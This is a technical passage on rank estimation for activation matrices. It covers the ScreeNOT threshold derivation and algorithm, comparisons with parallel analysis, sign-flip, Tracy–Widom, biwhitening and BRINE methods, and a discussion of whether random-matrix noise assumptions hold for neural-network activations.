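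ScreeNOT doesn't need to know the noise covariance, but a user who knows it can sometimes recover the signal better than the best cutoff on the original matrix $Y$ would. Multiplying $Y$ by the inverse square root of the covariance whitens the noise. If the noise is Gaussian, the singular vectors of the whitened matrix, transformed back to the original scale, match the signal at least as well as those of $Y$.

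### Why the threshold solves Ψ = −4

The derivation starts from the same comparison as for white noise. If a direction has true strength $x$, observed strength $y$ and cosine product $C$, keeping it instead of dropping it changes the loss by $y^2-2xyC$. The user sees only $y$, but the noise singular values $z_i$ determine the other two quantities. Define

$$\varphi(y)=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^p\frac{y}{y^2-z_i^2},\qquad \tilde\varphi(y)=\gamma\varphi(y)+\frac{1-\gamma}{y}.$$

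These are the two averages, without and with the padding zeros, whose product is $D(y)$ in the theory of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi. The theory gives

$$x^2=\frac{1}{D(y)},\qquad C=-\frac{2}{x^3D'(y)}.$$

$D$ falls as $y$ rises, so $D'$ is negative and $C$ is positive. Substituting both into the loss difference gives

$$y^2-2xyC=y^2+\frac{4y\,D(y)}{D'(y)}=y^2\left(1+\frac{4}{\Psi(y)}\right),$$

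where

$$\Psi(y)=\frac{y\,D'(y)}{D(y)}=y\left(\frac{\varphi'(y)}{\varphi(y)}+\frac{\tilde\varphi'(y)}{\tilde\varphi(y)}\right).$$

Since $\Psi$ is negative, keeping the direction lowers the loss exactly when $\Psi(y)>-4$. The optimal threshold is the point where $\Psi(y)=-4$.

$\Psi$ is the percentage change in $D$ when the observed strength $y$ rises by 1 percent. Since $D=1/x^2$, where $x$ is the true strength, $\Psi=-4$ at the threshold means that a 1 percent rise in the true strength raises the observed strength by half a percent. Near the bulk edge, the observed strength hardly responds to the true one, because noise accounts for most of it. Far above the edge, $\Psi$ approaches $-2$, and a 1 percent rise in the true strength raises the observed strength by nearly 1 percent.

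For white noise in a square matrix, $y=x+1/x$, and the response rate is $(x^2-1)/(x^2+1)$. Setting it to one half gives $x^2=3$ and the familiar threshold $4/\sqrt3$. If every noise singular value is 1 and the matrix is square, then $\varphi=\tilde\varphi=y/(y^2-1)$, so

$$\Psi(y)=2-\frac{4y^2}{y^2-1},$$

which equals $-4$ at $y=\sqrt3\approx1.73$. The formula is the same in both cases and only the noise singular values differ.

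The equation $\Psi(y)=-4$ always has exactly one solution above the bulk edge. For a single noise value $z$, the slope of $\log\frac{y}{y^2-z^2}$ against $\log y$ is $-1-\frac{2z^2}{y^2-z^2}$, which increases with $y$. An average of functions with increasing log-log slopes also has an increasing log-log slope, so $\Psi$ increases too. It tends to minus infinity at the bulk edge, because of the sixth assumption, and approaches $-2$ as $y$ grows, so it crosses $-4$ once.

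### The algorithm

The formula for $\Psi$ uses the singular values of the noise alone, but the user has only those of the signal plus noise. Most of the observed values are still good substitutes, because adding a signal of rank $r$ can shift the noise values by at most $r$ places in the ordering, which hardly matters among thousands. However, the few large signal values at the top would make the noise appear to extend far beyond its true edge. ScreeNOT therefore discards the top $k$ values and replaces them with estimates of the noise values there.

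The user supplies the singular values, the matrix dimensions and the rank bound $k$. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the singular values so that $y_1\ge y_2\ge\dots\ge y_p$.
2. Replace the top $k$ with imputed values, and leave the rest unchanged ($\tilde y_i=y_i$ for $i>k$):
$$\tilde y_i=y_{k+1}+\frac{k^{2/3}-(i-1)^{2/3}}{(2k)^{2/3}-k^{2/3}}\,(y_{k+1}-y_{2k+1}),\qquad i=1,\dots,k.$$
3. Compute $\varphi$, $\tilde\varphi$ and their derivatives with $\tilde y_i$ in place of the unknown $z_i$, and combine them into $\Psi$. The derivatives are
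$$\varphi'(y)=-\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^p\frac{y^2+\tilde y_i^2}{(y^2-\tilde y_i^2)^2},\qquad \tilde\varphi'(y)=\gamma\varphi'(y)-\frac{1-\gamma}{y^2}.$$
4. Find the value $\hat\theta$ above $\tilde y_1$ where $\Psi(\hat\theta)=-4$.
5. Keep every observed singular value greater than $\hat\theta$ and set the rest to zero.

The exponent $2/3$ comes from the square-root shape of the density near its edge. If the density at a distance $d$ below the edge is proportional to $\sqrt d$, the number of singular values within that distance is proportional to $d^{3/2}$, so the value with $i-1$ others above it is at a distance proportional to $(i-1)^{2/3}$ from the edge. The observed values $y_{k+1}$ and $y_{2k+1}$ determine the two remaining unknowns, the position of the edge and the constant of proportionality.

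For example, a 500-by-500 matrix of pure white noise has a 13th singular value of about 1.85 and a 25th of about 1.76, a gap of about 0.09. With $k=12$, the highest imputed value is $1/(2^{2/3}-1)\approx1.70$ times this gap above the 13th value, or $1.85+1.70\times0.09\approx2.00$, which is the correct bulk edge.

Anyone implementing the method should use the formula in step 2, because the passage in the paper that derives it reverses the sign of the gap, which would put the imputed values below $y_{k+1}$. The paper's algorithm listing and the R package's source code, *R/ScreeNOT.R* (Romanov, 2023), both have the correct sign.

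The code solves step 4 by binary search. It starts at the largest value in the filled-in noise spectrum, doubles an upper limit until $\Psi$ reaches $-4$, and then repeatedly halves the interval. The search takes negligible computation compared with the SVD. The user doesn't have to rescale the matrix or estimate the noise level, because multiplying every singular value by a constant multiplies the threshold by the same constant.

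Donoho and colleagues provide Python and R packages and Matlab code. The R function takes the matrix and $k$, and returns the threshold, the number of components retained and the reconstructed matrix. It doesn't centre the matrix, so the mean activation can count as a direction unless the user subtracts it first.

### Imputation, clipping and zeros

Donoho and colleagues consider two simpler ways to fill the gap. One replaces the top $k$ values with zeros. The other, called clipping, replaces each with $y_{k+1}$. All three methods give the correct threshold in the limit if $k$ becomes negligible relative to $p$.

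The three methods give different thresholds when $k$ is a noticeable fraction of $p$. For white noise in a large square matrix, with $k$ equal to 4 percent of the columns, the correct threshold is 2.31. Clipping lowers it to 2.25 and zeros lower it to 2.14, because both remove noise values close to the edge, which have the most influence on $\Psi$. Imputation replaces them with values close to the originals, so the threshold stays at 2.31.

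In simulations, too, imputation was almost always much closer to the correct threshold than the other two methods. Donoho and colleagues tested several kinds of noise, with ten signals and $k=20$, and averaged each method's distance from the correct threshold over 50 trials at each matrix size. Imputation is the default in the R package. They don't claim that it is the best possible method, and they suggest a different exponent if there is reason to think that the bulk edge has another shape.

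### What the theorems guarantee

The loss changes only when the threshold passes an observed singular value, because that changes which directions are kept. If keeping three directions is best, any threshold between the fourth and third singular values gives the same reconstruction, so an estimated threshold only has to fall between those two values.

For a given signal, the optimal interval is the gap that contains the solution of $\Psi=-4$. Donoho and colleagues show that this solution is the only fixed threshold that lies in the optimal interval for every possible signal.

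An oracle that knows the true signal $X$ picks the best hard threshold for each matrix. By Theorem 1, the oracle's loss converges to a fixed value as the matrix grows. The loss of any sequence of thresholds that converges to a point inside the optimal interval converges to the same value.

Theorem 2 extends the exact optimality on individual matrices from white noise to any noise that meets the assumptions. With probability 1, these thresholds have exactly the same loss as the oracle once the matrix is large enough. Thresholds that converge to a point outside the optimal interval eventually do worse by at least a fixed amount. As with white noise, the exception is when a signal's observed value converges to the optimal threshold itself, because whether keeping that signal helps then depends on chance.

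Theorem 3 shows that ScreeNOT can find a threshold like those in Theorems 1 and 2 without knowing the noise. If $k$ is at least the true rank and $k/p$ shrinks to zero, the estimated threshold converges to the correct one, whichever of the three ways of filling the gap is used. ScreeNOT's loss then converges to the oracle's and, outside the same exceptional case, eventually equals it.

None of the theorems gives a matrix size at which ScreeNOT becomes exactly optimal. A separate result shows that the error in the threshold is at most of order $(k+1)/p$. The $k/p$ part comes from the values that ScreeNOT replaced, and the $1/p$ part comes from random variation in the noise spectrum. With 4,096 neurons and $k=100$, $(k+1)/p$ is about 0.025, but the bound multiplies this by a constant that depends on the noise.

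This bound has stricter conditions than the theorems. The noise must be independent from one input to the next, and the optimal threshold must exceed $(1+\sqrt\gamma)\sqrt{\lambda_+}$, where $\lambda_+$ is the largest noise variance along any direction. White noise always meets the second condition, but correlated noise often does not. For variances spread evenly from 1 to 10 and $\gamma=0.5$, the optimal threshold is 4.96, but it would have to exceed 5.40. Even the noise with variances of only 1 and 10 narrowly fails the condition, with an optimal threshold of 5.34. Donoho and colleagues suspect that the condition is unnecessary and that their proof needs it only because it uses an earlier theorem with a technical requirement.

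### Tests on simulated matrices

In the simplest test, the 500-by-500 example with signal strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, Donoho and colleagues ran ScreeNOT with $k=12$, three times the true rank. Its threshold fell between the third and fourth observed singular values, so it kept three directions, the same number as an exhaustive search using the true signal. Many other cutoffs would have given the same answer because the signal strengths are far apart.

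The published version of the paper replaced this case with a harder one. Donoho and colleagues used the 1,000-by-1,000 noise matrix with a correlation of 0.4 between neighbouring rows, and a signal of rank 10 whose strengths rise in equal steps from 1.0 to 2.35. With $k=15$, ScreeNOT again kept three directions, and again no other number gave a lower loss. When the researchers judged the elbow of the scree plot by eye, they kept six, which raised the loss from 26.4 to 31.3. The large-matrix formulas also predict keeping three, because only signals stronger than about 1.97 are worth keeping in this noise. They predict that the white-noise threshold of 2.31 would have kept the six signals stronger than about 1.50, the same number as the elbow.

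The paper's main numerical tests use white noise with $\gamma=0.5$ and signals of strength 0.5, 1.0, 1.3, 2.5 and 5.2. The rank is 5 and $k$ is 20. In this noise, a signal must exceed 0.84 to be detectable and 1.48 to be worth keeping, so four are detectable and the best threshold keeps two. On a 1,000-by-500 matrix, ScreeNOT's threshold fell inside the optimal interval with all three ways of filling the gap, while cutting at the bulk edge gave a higher loss.

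Donoho and colleagues then repeated the test 50 times at each of several sizes and counted how often each threshold matched the oracle exactly. The true optimal threshold, which a real user wouldn't know, matched it most often. Among the estimated thresholds, the one based on imputation did best. They had chosen signals far from the cutoff, as Theorem 2 requires.

A further test varied the strength of a single signal. The choice of method mattered most when the signal was close to the optimal threshold, where a small error in the cutoff can change whether a direction is kept. Such an error adds little loss, because keeping and dropping the direction have nearly equal losses there. These borderline cases therefore matter little for reconstruction, but they can still change the number of directions kept.

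All these matrices have a low-rank signal and noise that is independent of the signal. The tests show that the method works at realistic sizes when the model is correct, but they provide no evidence about data that violates the model.

### The rank bound is a ceiling on the count

ScreeNOT can never keep more than $k$ directions, and the proof takes only a few lines. In step 2, the fraction in front of the gap $y_{k+1}-y_{2k+1}$ is positive for every $i$ from 1 to $k$, and the gap itself can't be negative. So every imputed value is at least $y_{k+1}$. The search in step 4 considers only thresholds above the largest of these, which gives

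$$\hat\theta>\tilde y_1\ge y_{k+1}\ge y_{k+2}\ge\dots\ge y_p.$$

Every singular value from the $(k+1)$-th onwards is therefore below the threshold, and at most $k$ remain. The same limit applies with clipping or zeros, because either one makes $y_{k+1}$ the largest value in the noise spectrum.

ScreeNOT keeps at most $k$ directions, even if $k$ is set too low. In the rank-10 example, the best choice was to keep three directions, but a user who had set $k=2$ would have kept at most two. ScreeNOT would have included the third observed singular value in its estimate of the noise spectrum and set the threshold above it. If the number of retained directions equals $k$, the bound may have determined the result.

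It's safer to set the bound $k$ too high than too low, and Donoho and colleagues write that it may be very loose. But imputation requires $2k+1<p$, so for a layer with 4,096 neurons $k$ can be at most 2,047, and the retained count can't exceed that for any data. Donoho and colleagues also expect poor results well below this limit, when $k$ is large compared to $p$.

The groups-of-five example shows how imputation can fail when $k$ is large. The upper cluster has 200 noise values, all close to 1.7. With $k=50$, both $y_{51}$ and $y_{101}$ are in this cluster, and imputation extends it correctly. With $k=150$, $y_{151}$ is about 1.70, but $y_{301}$ is in the lower cluster, at about 0.75. The square-root rule treats the gap between the clusters as part of a smooth edge and puts the top of the noise at about 3.3 instead of 1.81. ScreeNOT would then discard any signal with an observed strength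 between 2.1 and 3.3, although keeping it would reduce the loss.

Su and Wu's method, eOptShrink, removes the need for a rank bound. It estimates the number of detectable signals from the data, uses that number to reconstruct the noise spectrum, and then shrinks the singular values instead of applying a hard threshold. It allows correlation across both rows and columns, if one fixed covariance matrix describes the rows and another describes the columns. In their simulations, its rank estimate was more accurate than the number of components ScreeNOT kept. This comparison somewhat favours eOptShrink, because ScreeNOT minimizes squared error and so drops signals that are detectable but too noisy to reduce that error.

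## Is the number of singular values kept an estimate of the rank?

Researchers often report the number of singular values above a cutoff as the estimated rank, but this number may estimate any of three quantities, depending on the cutoff. The true rank is the number of directions in the signal $X$. The detectable count is the number of directions strong enough to produce a singular value above the noise bulk. The denoising count is the number of directions to keep to minimize squared-error loss. In the six-direction example, these were 6, 5 and 3.

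ScreeNOT estimates the denoising count, so it may leave out directions that are real and clearly detectable. More data brings the detectable count closer to the true rank, but the denoising count can stay below the true rank no matter how many inputs the researcher collects, as it did in that example.

Donoho and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote. They write that the goal of many scientific projects is to find the number of statistically significant factors, regardless of the squared error, and that parallel analysis, described below, may be preferable for that purpose.

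No cutoff on singular values can reliably recover the true rank, because some directions may be below the detection limit. Methods designed for counting estimate the number of detectable directions, which is a lower bound on the true rank if their assumptions about the noise hold.

Even the true rank may differ from what a researcher wants to count, such as the number of groups in the data. Hong and Cape (2026), in *Network Signflip Parallel Analysis for Selecting the Embedding Dimension*, simulate a graph with three communities of nodes in which only two eigenvectors carry information about the communities. Similarly, when activations from three groups are centred by subtracting the overall average, the group averages span at most two dimensions.

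### Testing the largest singular value

The largest singular value of pure noise fluctuates around the bulk edge, so a value slightly above the edge may be due to chance. The Tracy–Widom law gives the distribution of this fluctuation. Johnstone, in *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices*, explains how to use it to test whether a value is larger than noise alone would plausibly produce.

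The null hypothesis is that the data contain only white Gaussian noise with variance 1. The researcher squares the largest singular value of the matrix, subtracts a centre $\mu$ and divides by a scale $\sigma_{TW}$:

$$\mu=\left(\sqrt{n-\tfrac12}+\sqrt{p-\tfrac12}\right)^2,\qquad \sigma_{TW}=\sqrt{\mu}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-\frac12}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p-\frac12}}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Under the null hypothesis, the test statistic exceeds about 0.98 in 5 percent of cases. In Johnstone's example of 10 observations of 10 variables, the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix is 4.25, which is above the bulk edge of 4 but not significant at the 5 percent level. The corresponding squared singular value of the data matrix is 42.5, $\mu$ is 38 and $\sigma_{TW}$ is 5.34, so the test statistic is $(42.5 - 38)/5.34 \approx 0.84$. Noise alone would produce a larger value about 6 percent of the time.

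In a large matrix, the test's cutoff is very close to the bulk edge. For 4,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, on the scale of the six-direction example, the 5 percent cutoff is 1.503 and the bulk edge is 1.5. The test would therefore detect the fifth direction, at 1.54, which the denoising threshold drops. To get a count, the researcher tests the singular values in turn until one fails.

Correlated noise can cause a false detection, because the null hypothesis includes white noise. *Tracy-Widom Distribution for the Largest Eigenvalue of Real Sample Covariance Matrices* (2014) extends the Tracy-Widom law to noise with a general covariance matrix. However, the law's centre and scale then depend on the eigenvalues of that matrix, which someone analysing activations rarely knows.

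Ding and Yang (2020), in *Tracy-Widom distribution for heterogeneous Gram matrices with applications in signal detection*, avoid this problem with a ratio of gaps, which they take from earlier work by Onatski. The null hypothesis is that the rank is $r_0$, and the test statistic is

$$\max_{r_0<i\le r_*}\frac{y_i^2-y_{i+1}^2}{y_{i+1}^2-y_{i+2}^2},$$

where $r_*$ is an upper limit on the rank that the user chooses, like ScreeNOT's $k$. Subtracting neighbouring values removes the unknown edge, and dividing removes the unknown scale. An extra signal above the bulk leaves a large gap below it, which makes the ratio large. The user simulates white-noise matrices to see how large the ratio gets by chance, then raises $r_0$ from zero until the test no longer rejects it.

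Ding and Yang prove that this works when each noise entry has its own variance, as long as no small set of rows or columns is much noisier than the rest. Their proof assumes independent entries, but it also applies to Gaussian noise with one correlation pattern between neurons and another between inputs, because rotating the matrix turns such noise into independent entries with unequal variances without changing the singular values.

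### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, compares the data with artificial data that have the same variances but no correlations. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, describe the popular version by Buja and Eyuboglu:

1. Centre the matrix, then shuffle the entries within each column separately. Each neuron keeps its values, but they no longer line up with those of the other neurons.
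2. Compute the singular values of the shuffled matrix. Repeat this with new shuffles, typically 19 times.
3. Keep the first direction if its singular value exceeds the largest singular value of every shuffled matrix. Compare the second with the second-largest values, and so on, and stop at the first failure.

Parallel analysis uses the null hypothesis that neurons vary independently, so it counts correlated noise as signal. The groups-of-five example from the previous section has no signal, only noise with a correlation of 0.5 within each group of neurons. Shuffling removes the correlation and lowers the bulk edge from 1.81 to 1.10, so parallel analysis would count 200 directions. ScreeNOT with a rank bound of 50 would keep none. Whether 200 is wrong depends on what is being estimated, because factor analysis treats anything that several variables share as a factor.

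Parallel analysis has performed well on simulated data. Dobriban and Owen cite a 1986 comparison by Zwick and Velicer in which it was consistently accurate, and about 65 percent of its errors were overestimates.

Dobriban and Owen's method replaces the shuffling with a calculation. It measures the variance of each column, uses random-matrix theory to compute the bulk edge for uncorrelated noise with those variances, and keeps every singular value above the edge. It gives the same result on every run and was 10 to 15 times faster than shuffling in their timing tests. They prove that in large matrices it selects every direction that is clearly above the noise and none that is clearly below, if the noise is uncorrelated between neurons and no signal is concentrated on a few neurons. Because the cutoff is exactly at the edge, pure noise can exceed it by chance, so they suggest raising it by 5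 percent to prevent this.

Both versions can miss weak signals when another is very strong, a problem Dobriban and Owen call shadowing. The strong signal adds to the columns' variance, and the method treats all of that variance as noise. In the six-direction example, if the signals are spread evenly over the neurons, they raise each column's variance by about 11 percent. The cutoff rises from 1.50 to 1.58, so the method misses the fifth direction and the fourth becomes borderline.

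The remedy is deflation, in which the researcher subtracts each accepted direction from the matrix and then recomputes the cutoff. Removing the strongest of the six directions brings the cutoff back to about 1.51.

Deflation can also get out of control, as it did when Dobriban and Owen analyzed genetic data from 1,043 people, with 9,730 variants per person. Each subtraction lowered the cutoff enough for the next direction to pass, until nothing was left:

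| Method | Directions counted |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis with shuffling | 212 |
| Deterministic version | 122 |
| Deterministic version with deflation | 1,042 |
| Deflation with a higher cutoff, based on squared error | 4 |

Nobody knows the true number of factors in these data. The people came from 51 populations, so there may be many. Dobriban and Owen plotted the singular vectors and saw clear clusters in at least the first eight. They consider the count of 4 conservative and believe that the first two methods selected many more factors than can be estimated well from the data. The method that returned 4 uses the same squared-error criterion as ScreeNOT, so 4 is the number of factors to keep for denoising.

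### Random sign flips

Shuffling a column also fails when some inputs are noisier than others. In *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020) give an example in which half the rows have noise variance 0.1 and the other half 0.9. Shuffling mixes the two, so every entry of the shuffled matrix has variance 0.5. The strongest directions of the real noise come mainly from the noisier rows, and they are stronger than any direction in the shuffled matrix. In another of their examples, with one signal and uneven noise, parallel analysis counted eleven directions.

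Their alternative leaves every entry in place and flips its sign with probability one half. If the noise entries are independent and symmetric around zero, flipping doesn't change their distribution, whatever their variances. But it scrambles the signal, because a low-rank matrix depends on a consistent pattern of signs. The largest singular value of the flipped matrix therefore estimates the top of the noise bulk. The user repeats the flips $T$ times and keeps the observed singular values that exceed the largest singular value across all the flipped matrices.

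If there is no signal, the chance of counting even one direction with $T$ flips is at most $1/(T+1)$ for a matrix of any size, so 19 flips are enough to keep the false-positive rate at or below 5 percent. The proof requires symmetric noise. For large matrices, Hong and colleagues show that the method can find the right count without symmetry, as long as flipping does not move the edge of the noise bulk and the signals are spread over many rows and columns.

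Flipping entries independently destroys correlations, just as shuffling does, and would also give a count of 200 in the groups-of-five example. A researcher who knew the groups could preserve the correlation by flipping all five entries of a group together for each input, which would put the cutoff at the true bulk edge.

Hong and colleagues tested this idea on 500-by-300 matrices with one signal and noise entries that were dependent within blocks of 25 rows and 15 columns. Flipping whole blocks gave the right count at every strength of dependence they tried. The other methods overestimated the rank as the dependence grew. Removing the correlation beforehand, using the same blocks, helped those methods when the correlation was weak or moderate, but not when it was strong.

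For the light spectra of 5,000 quasars, measured at 1,081 wavelengths, the estimated number of directions ranged from 1 to 1,080 depending on the method. Noise in these data varies between spectra and between wavelengths. Sign flips gave 2 directions, or 4 when each singular value was compared with its own counterpart in the flipped matrices. Shuffling gave 1, or 133 with the counterpart comparison, and two methods that penalize model complexity each gave 1,080. The scree plot shows two strong components and two weaker ones slightly above the rest, which fits the sign-flip results, though the true number is again unknown.

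### Reshaping the noise before counting

Another approach is to transform the matrix so that its noise behaves like white noise, then count the singular values above the white-noise bulk edge. An invertible transformation of the rows or columns preserves the signal's rank, but it can change how many of the signal's directions are detectable.

If the researcher knows the noise covariance $\Sigma$ between neurons, whitening $Y$ with $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ can reveal signals in directions where the noise is weak. In the groups-of-five example, a signal along one of the 800 quieter directions needs a strength of about 1.62 to appear above the bulk edge of the original matrix, but only 0.22 after whitening. However, $\Sigma$ is hard to obtain because the observed covariance includes the signal.

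Landa, Zhang and Kluger (2021), in *Biwhitening Reveals the Rank of a Count Matrix*, solve this problem for counts, such as the number of times each word appears in each document. They assume independent entries with a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Each observed count is then an unbiased estimate of its own noise variance. Their method, biwhitening, has three steps:

1. Find a positive factor $a_i$ for each row and $b_j$ for each column so that the scaled counts $a_iY_{ij}b_j$ add up to $p$ in every row and $n$ in every column. A standard algorithm does this by rescaling rows and columns in turn.
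2. Multiply each original count by $\sqrt{a_ib_j}$. The noise variance now averages about 1 in every row and every column.
3. Count the singular values above $\sqrt n+\sqrt p$.

The individual variances can still differ after scaling, but Landa and colleagues prove that the Marchenko–Pastur law holds in the large-matrix limit if the averages are equal and the Poisson means are not too unequal. In a simulated 300-by-1,000 matrix of rank 10, the original spectrum decayed gradually with no visible gap, but after biwhitening exactly ten values stood clearly above the edge. The method also works for other distributions whose variance is a quadratic function of the mean, including the binomial and gamma distributions.

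Landa, Strino and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Noise Equalization for Large Data Matrices under General Variance Profiles*, remove the need for any relationship between mean and variance. Their method, BRINE, allows every entry to have its own unknown noise variance, but still assumes that the entries are independent. For each row $i$ it computes

$$g_i=\left[(YY^\top+I)^{-1}\right]_{ii},$$

after dividing the matrix by its median singular value, and it does the same for columns with $Y^\top Y$. A noisy row has a small $g_i$. A few strong signals hardly affect these numbers, because the inverse gives little weight to large singular values. If the noise variances had equal averages across rows and across columns, random-matrix theory predicts a single value for all rows and another for all columns. BRINE rescales the rows or the columns to bring the numbers closer to these values, and repeats.

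Landa and colleagues tested BRINE on a simulated 1,000-by-2,000 matrix with ten strong signals, ten weak ones and a few very noisy rows and columns. Before rescaling, 31 eigenvalues were above the edge of the main noise bulk, even though the weak signals were below it. After rescaling, exactly 20 were above the Marchenko–Pastur edge. BRINE also brought the spectra of eleven biological datasets close to the Marchenko–Pastur law.

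Rescaling rows and columns cannot remove correlation. In the groups-of-five example, every neuron already has the same noise variance, so BRINE would have nothing to equalize and the 200 noise directions would stay above the cutoff. When Landa and colleagues mixed the rows of a noise matrix to make its entries dependent, the spectrum fit the law when the mixing was weak but departed from it as the mixing got stronger. They suggest using a poor fit as a sign that the model is wrong.

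### Reconstructing the signal without a count

A researcher who only wants a cleaner version of the activation matrix doesn't need to decide how many directions are real. Optimal shrinkage gives each direction its ideal weight $xC$. Substituting the formulas for $x$ and $C$ from the derivation of ScreeNOT gives

$$xC=-\frac{2D(y)}{D'(y)}=\frac{2y}{|\Psi(y)|}.$$

Nadakuditi's OptShrink algorithm (2014) uses this weight, and ScreeNOT already estimates the function $\Psi$. At ScreeNOT's threshold, $\Psi=-4$ and the ideal weight is half the observed singular value. A hard threshold therefore rounds each ideal weight up to the full observed singular value if it is more than half that value, and down to zero otherwise.

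In the six-direction example, the ideal weights of the five detectable directions are 99, 74, 59, 30 and 21 percent of their observed values. With shrinkage, it matters much less whether a direction just above the bulk edge is real, because its weight is close to zero either way.

### Matching the method to the target

The methods in this table apply to a centred matrix. Each requires its noise assumption to hold. The methods for the detectable count can give different results because some transform the matrix first.

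| Target | Suitable method | Assumption about the noise |
|---|---|---|
| True rank | None in general; the detectable count gives a lower bound | Depends on the counting method |
| Whether there is any signal | Tracy–Widom test | White, with known variance |
| Detectable count | Parallel analysis, shuffled or deterministic | Uncorrelated between neurons, equally strong for every input |
| Detectable count | Random sign flips | Independent, symmetric entries with any variances; known blocks if entries are dependent |
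| Detectable count | Ratio of gaps | Independent entries with uneven variances, or Gaussian noise with separate row and column correlations |
| Detectable count | Whitening, then the bulk edge | Known covariance |
| Detectable count | Biwhitening, then the bulk edge | Independent entries with variance a quadratic function of the mean |
| Detectable count | BRINE, then the bulk edge | Independent entries with any positive variances |
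| Number worth keeping to minimize squared error | ScreeNOT | Correlation allowed, if the noise singular values form a bulk with no outliers |
| Reconstruction, with no count needed | Optimal shrinkage | Similar to ScreeNOT's |

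## What counts as noise in activations, and do the assumptions hold?

Every counting method so far assumes something about the noise $Z$, but it isn't obvious what the noise in a neural network is. A trained network computes its activations from the input by a fixed formula, so running the same text twice gives the same activations, including the supposed noise. The exception is when the user turns on dropout, which switches off neurons at random and is normally used only in training. Language models pick their next token at random, but that doesn't affect the activations for a given text.

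Small differences do occur in practice. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which found that language model services give different outputs for the same input mainly because the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, varies with load. A researcher who controls the batch size can remove this variation.

### Four possible meanings of noise

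Rounding error is the closest thing to physical noise in activations. Many models store activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose rounding error is at most 0.4 percent of each number. The squared errors from rounding a matrix once add up to less than 0.002 percent of the sum of its squared entries. Errors can build up over many layers, but each one is so small that rounding probably doesn't produce most of the spectrum. Rounding error also grows with the size of the number, so it isn't independent of the signal.

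Noise could also mean sampling variation. A researcher draws inputs from a much larger body of text, and another draw would give a different matrix. The difference shrinks as the sample grows. With 4,096 neurons and the 10 million vectors that Wang and colleagues recorded, white noise would have singular values between 0.98 and 1.02, so sampling alone could not make one direction look much stronger than another. A new draw also changes the signal, so sampling variation is not a separate matrix added to a fixed signal.

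A third candidate for noise is context that is irrelevant to the researcher's question. Someone studying toxicity may regard topic and grammar as noise, although topic is signal for someone studying topics. The rank of the same activation matrix therefore depends on the question. ScreeNOT does not take the question as an input, so it would count a strong topic direction as signal in both studies.

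Finally, the bulk may consist of thousands of weak features that are real and possibly useful, but that together can be impossible to distinguish from noise. Suppose that 1,000 independent features have equal variance and lie along perpendicular directions in a layer with 1,000 neurons. Rotating the activation matrix gives one column per feature, and its entries are independent with equal variance. Its singular values therefore follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, even though every column is a feature. A good fit to the law shows that the activations have no preferred directions, but it doesn't show that they are meaningless.

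### How brain recordings differ

Neuroscientists can measure noise by showing an animal the same picture more than once. They treat the part of the response that repeats as signal and the rest as noise, which includes small variations in how the neurons respond and errors from the recording equipment.

*Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* uses repeated trials in brain scans of eight people to estimate separate covariance matrices for the signal and the noise. Each matrix has its own spectrum, so the method doesn't need to assume the shape of the noise bulk. *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* instead divides the recorded neurons into two halves and computes the covariance between them. Noise that affects only one neuron appears in only one half, so it contributes nothing to that covariance on average.

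Even after such corrections, the signal in brain recordings doesn't have a clear low rank. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* keeps only variance that is related to the stimulus and generalizes to held-out data. The spectrum of this variance follows a power law, falling as a fixed power of the rank position $i$, across nearly four orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* finds a power law with an exponent near 1 in macaque visual cortex, as an earlier study had found in mice. The macaque data covered only 166 neurons, compared with about 10,000 for the mice, so they are weaker evidence about the far end of the spectrum.

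A long tail of small singular values can be signal. Networks have no repeated trials to separate signal from noise, so a researcher has to justify treating the tail as noise.

### The case for the noise model

The simplest argument for the assumptions is that some activation spectra have the expected shape. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) describes the spectra of deep networks as a large noisy bulk with a few outliers that hold most of the variance. It plots the spectra of BERT-base at increasing depths against the Marchenko–Pastur upper edge.

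A stronger test is to remove the bulk and check whether the network still performs well. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* fits the law to a layer's activations, keeps only the directions above the edge, retrains the smaller network to match the previous version's outputs, and moves on to the next layer. For BERT-base, this removed 80.9 percent of the parameters, while average accuracy on three language tasks rose by 1.8 percent. The removed directions were evidently unnecessary for these tasks, but retraining could have restored any lost information, and classifying sentences may not require much of what BERT computes. The user also sets the noise variance to a chosen quantile of the observed eigenvalues, and quantiles near the median gave the best trade-off between size and accuracy.

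Individual activations can also look like Gaussian noise. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied activations from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The raw values were far from Gaussian, but subtracting the mean vector brought them much closer. This finding describes each neuron separately, whereas the Marchenko–Pastur law requires independence across the whole matrix. Cao and colleagues state that they do not assume the values for different tokens are independent. Neurons can also each be perfectly Gaussian and still be so strongly correlated that a few directions hold most of the variance.

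### Fixed low rank against power-law spectra

ScreeNOT's theorems assume that the signal has a fixed, low rank and that the noise singular values have an upper edge, but a power-law spectrum satisfies neither assumption.

Researchers usually fit the power law $\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$ to the eigenvalues of the centred covariance matrix, so the singular values fall as $i^{-\alpha/2}$. In *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations* (2025), Liu, Paquette and Sous reported that transformer activations consistently follow such a law with $\alpha$ below 1, and that $\alpha$ rises gradually across layers and with fine-tuning.

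*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives a second set of measurements. The steepest power laws, with exponents above 1, occurred in deep layers before training, so learning can't be the only source of these power laws. In trained models, and in shallower layers, the exponent was often below 1.

The input data may be another source of the tail. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) passes CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, through a network with four hidden layers and random weights. The spectra of the images and of every layer are close to power laws, though the decay gets slightly slower with depth. Theory predicts that a random linear layer leaves the exponent unchanged. In these cases the tail is structure that the untrained network inherited from its inputs.

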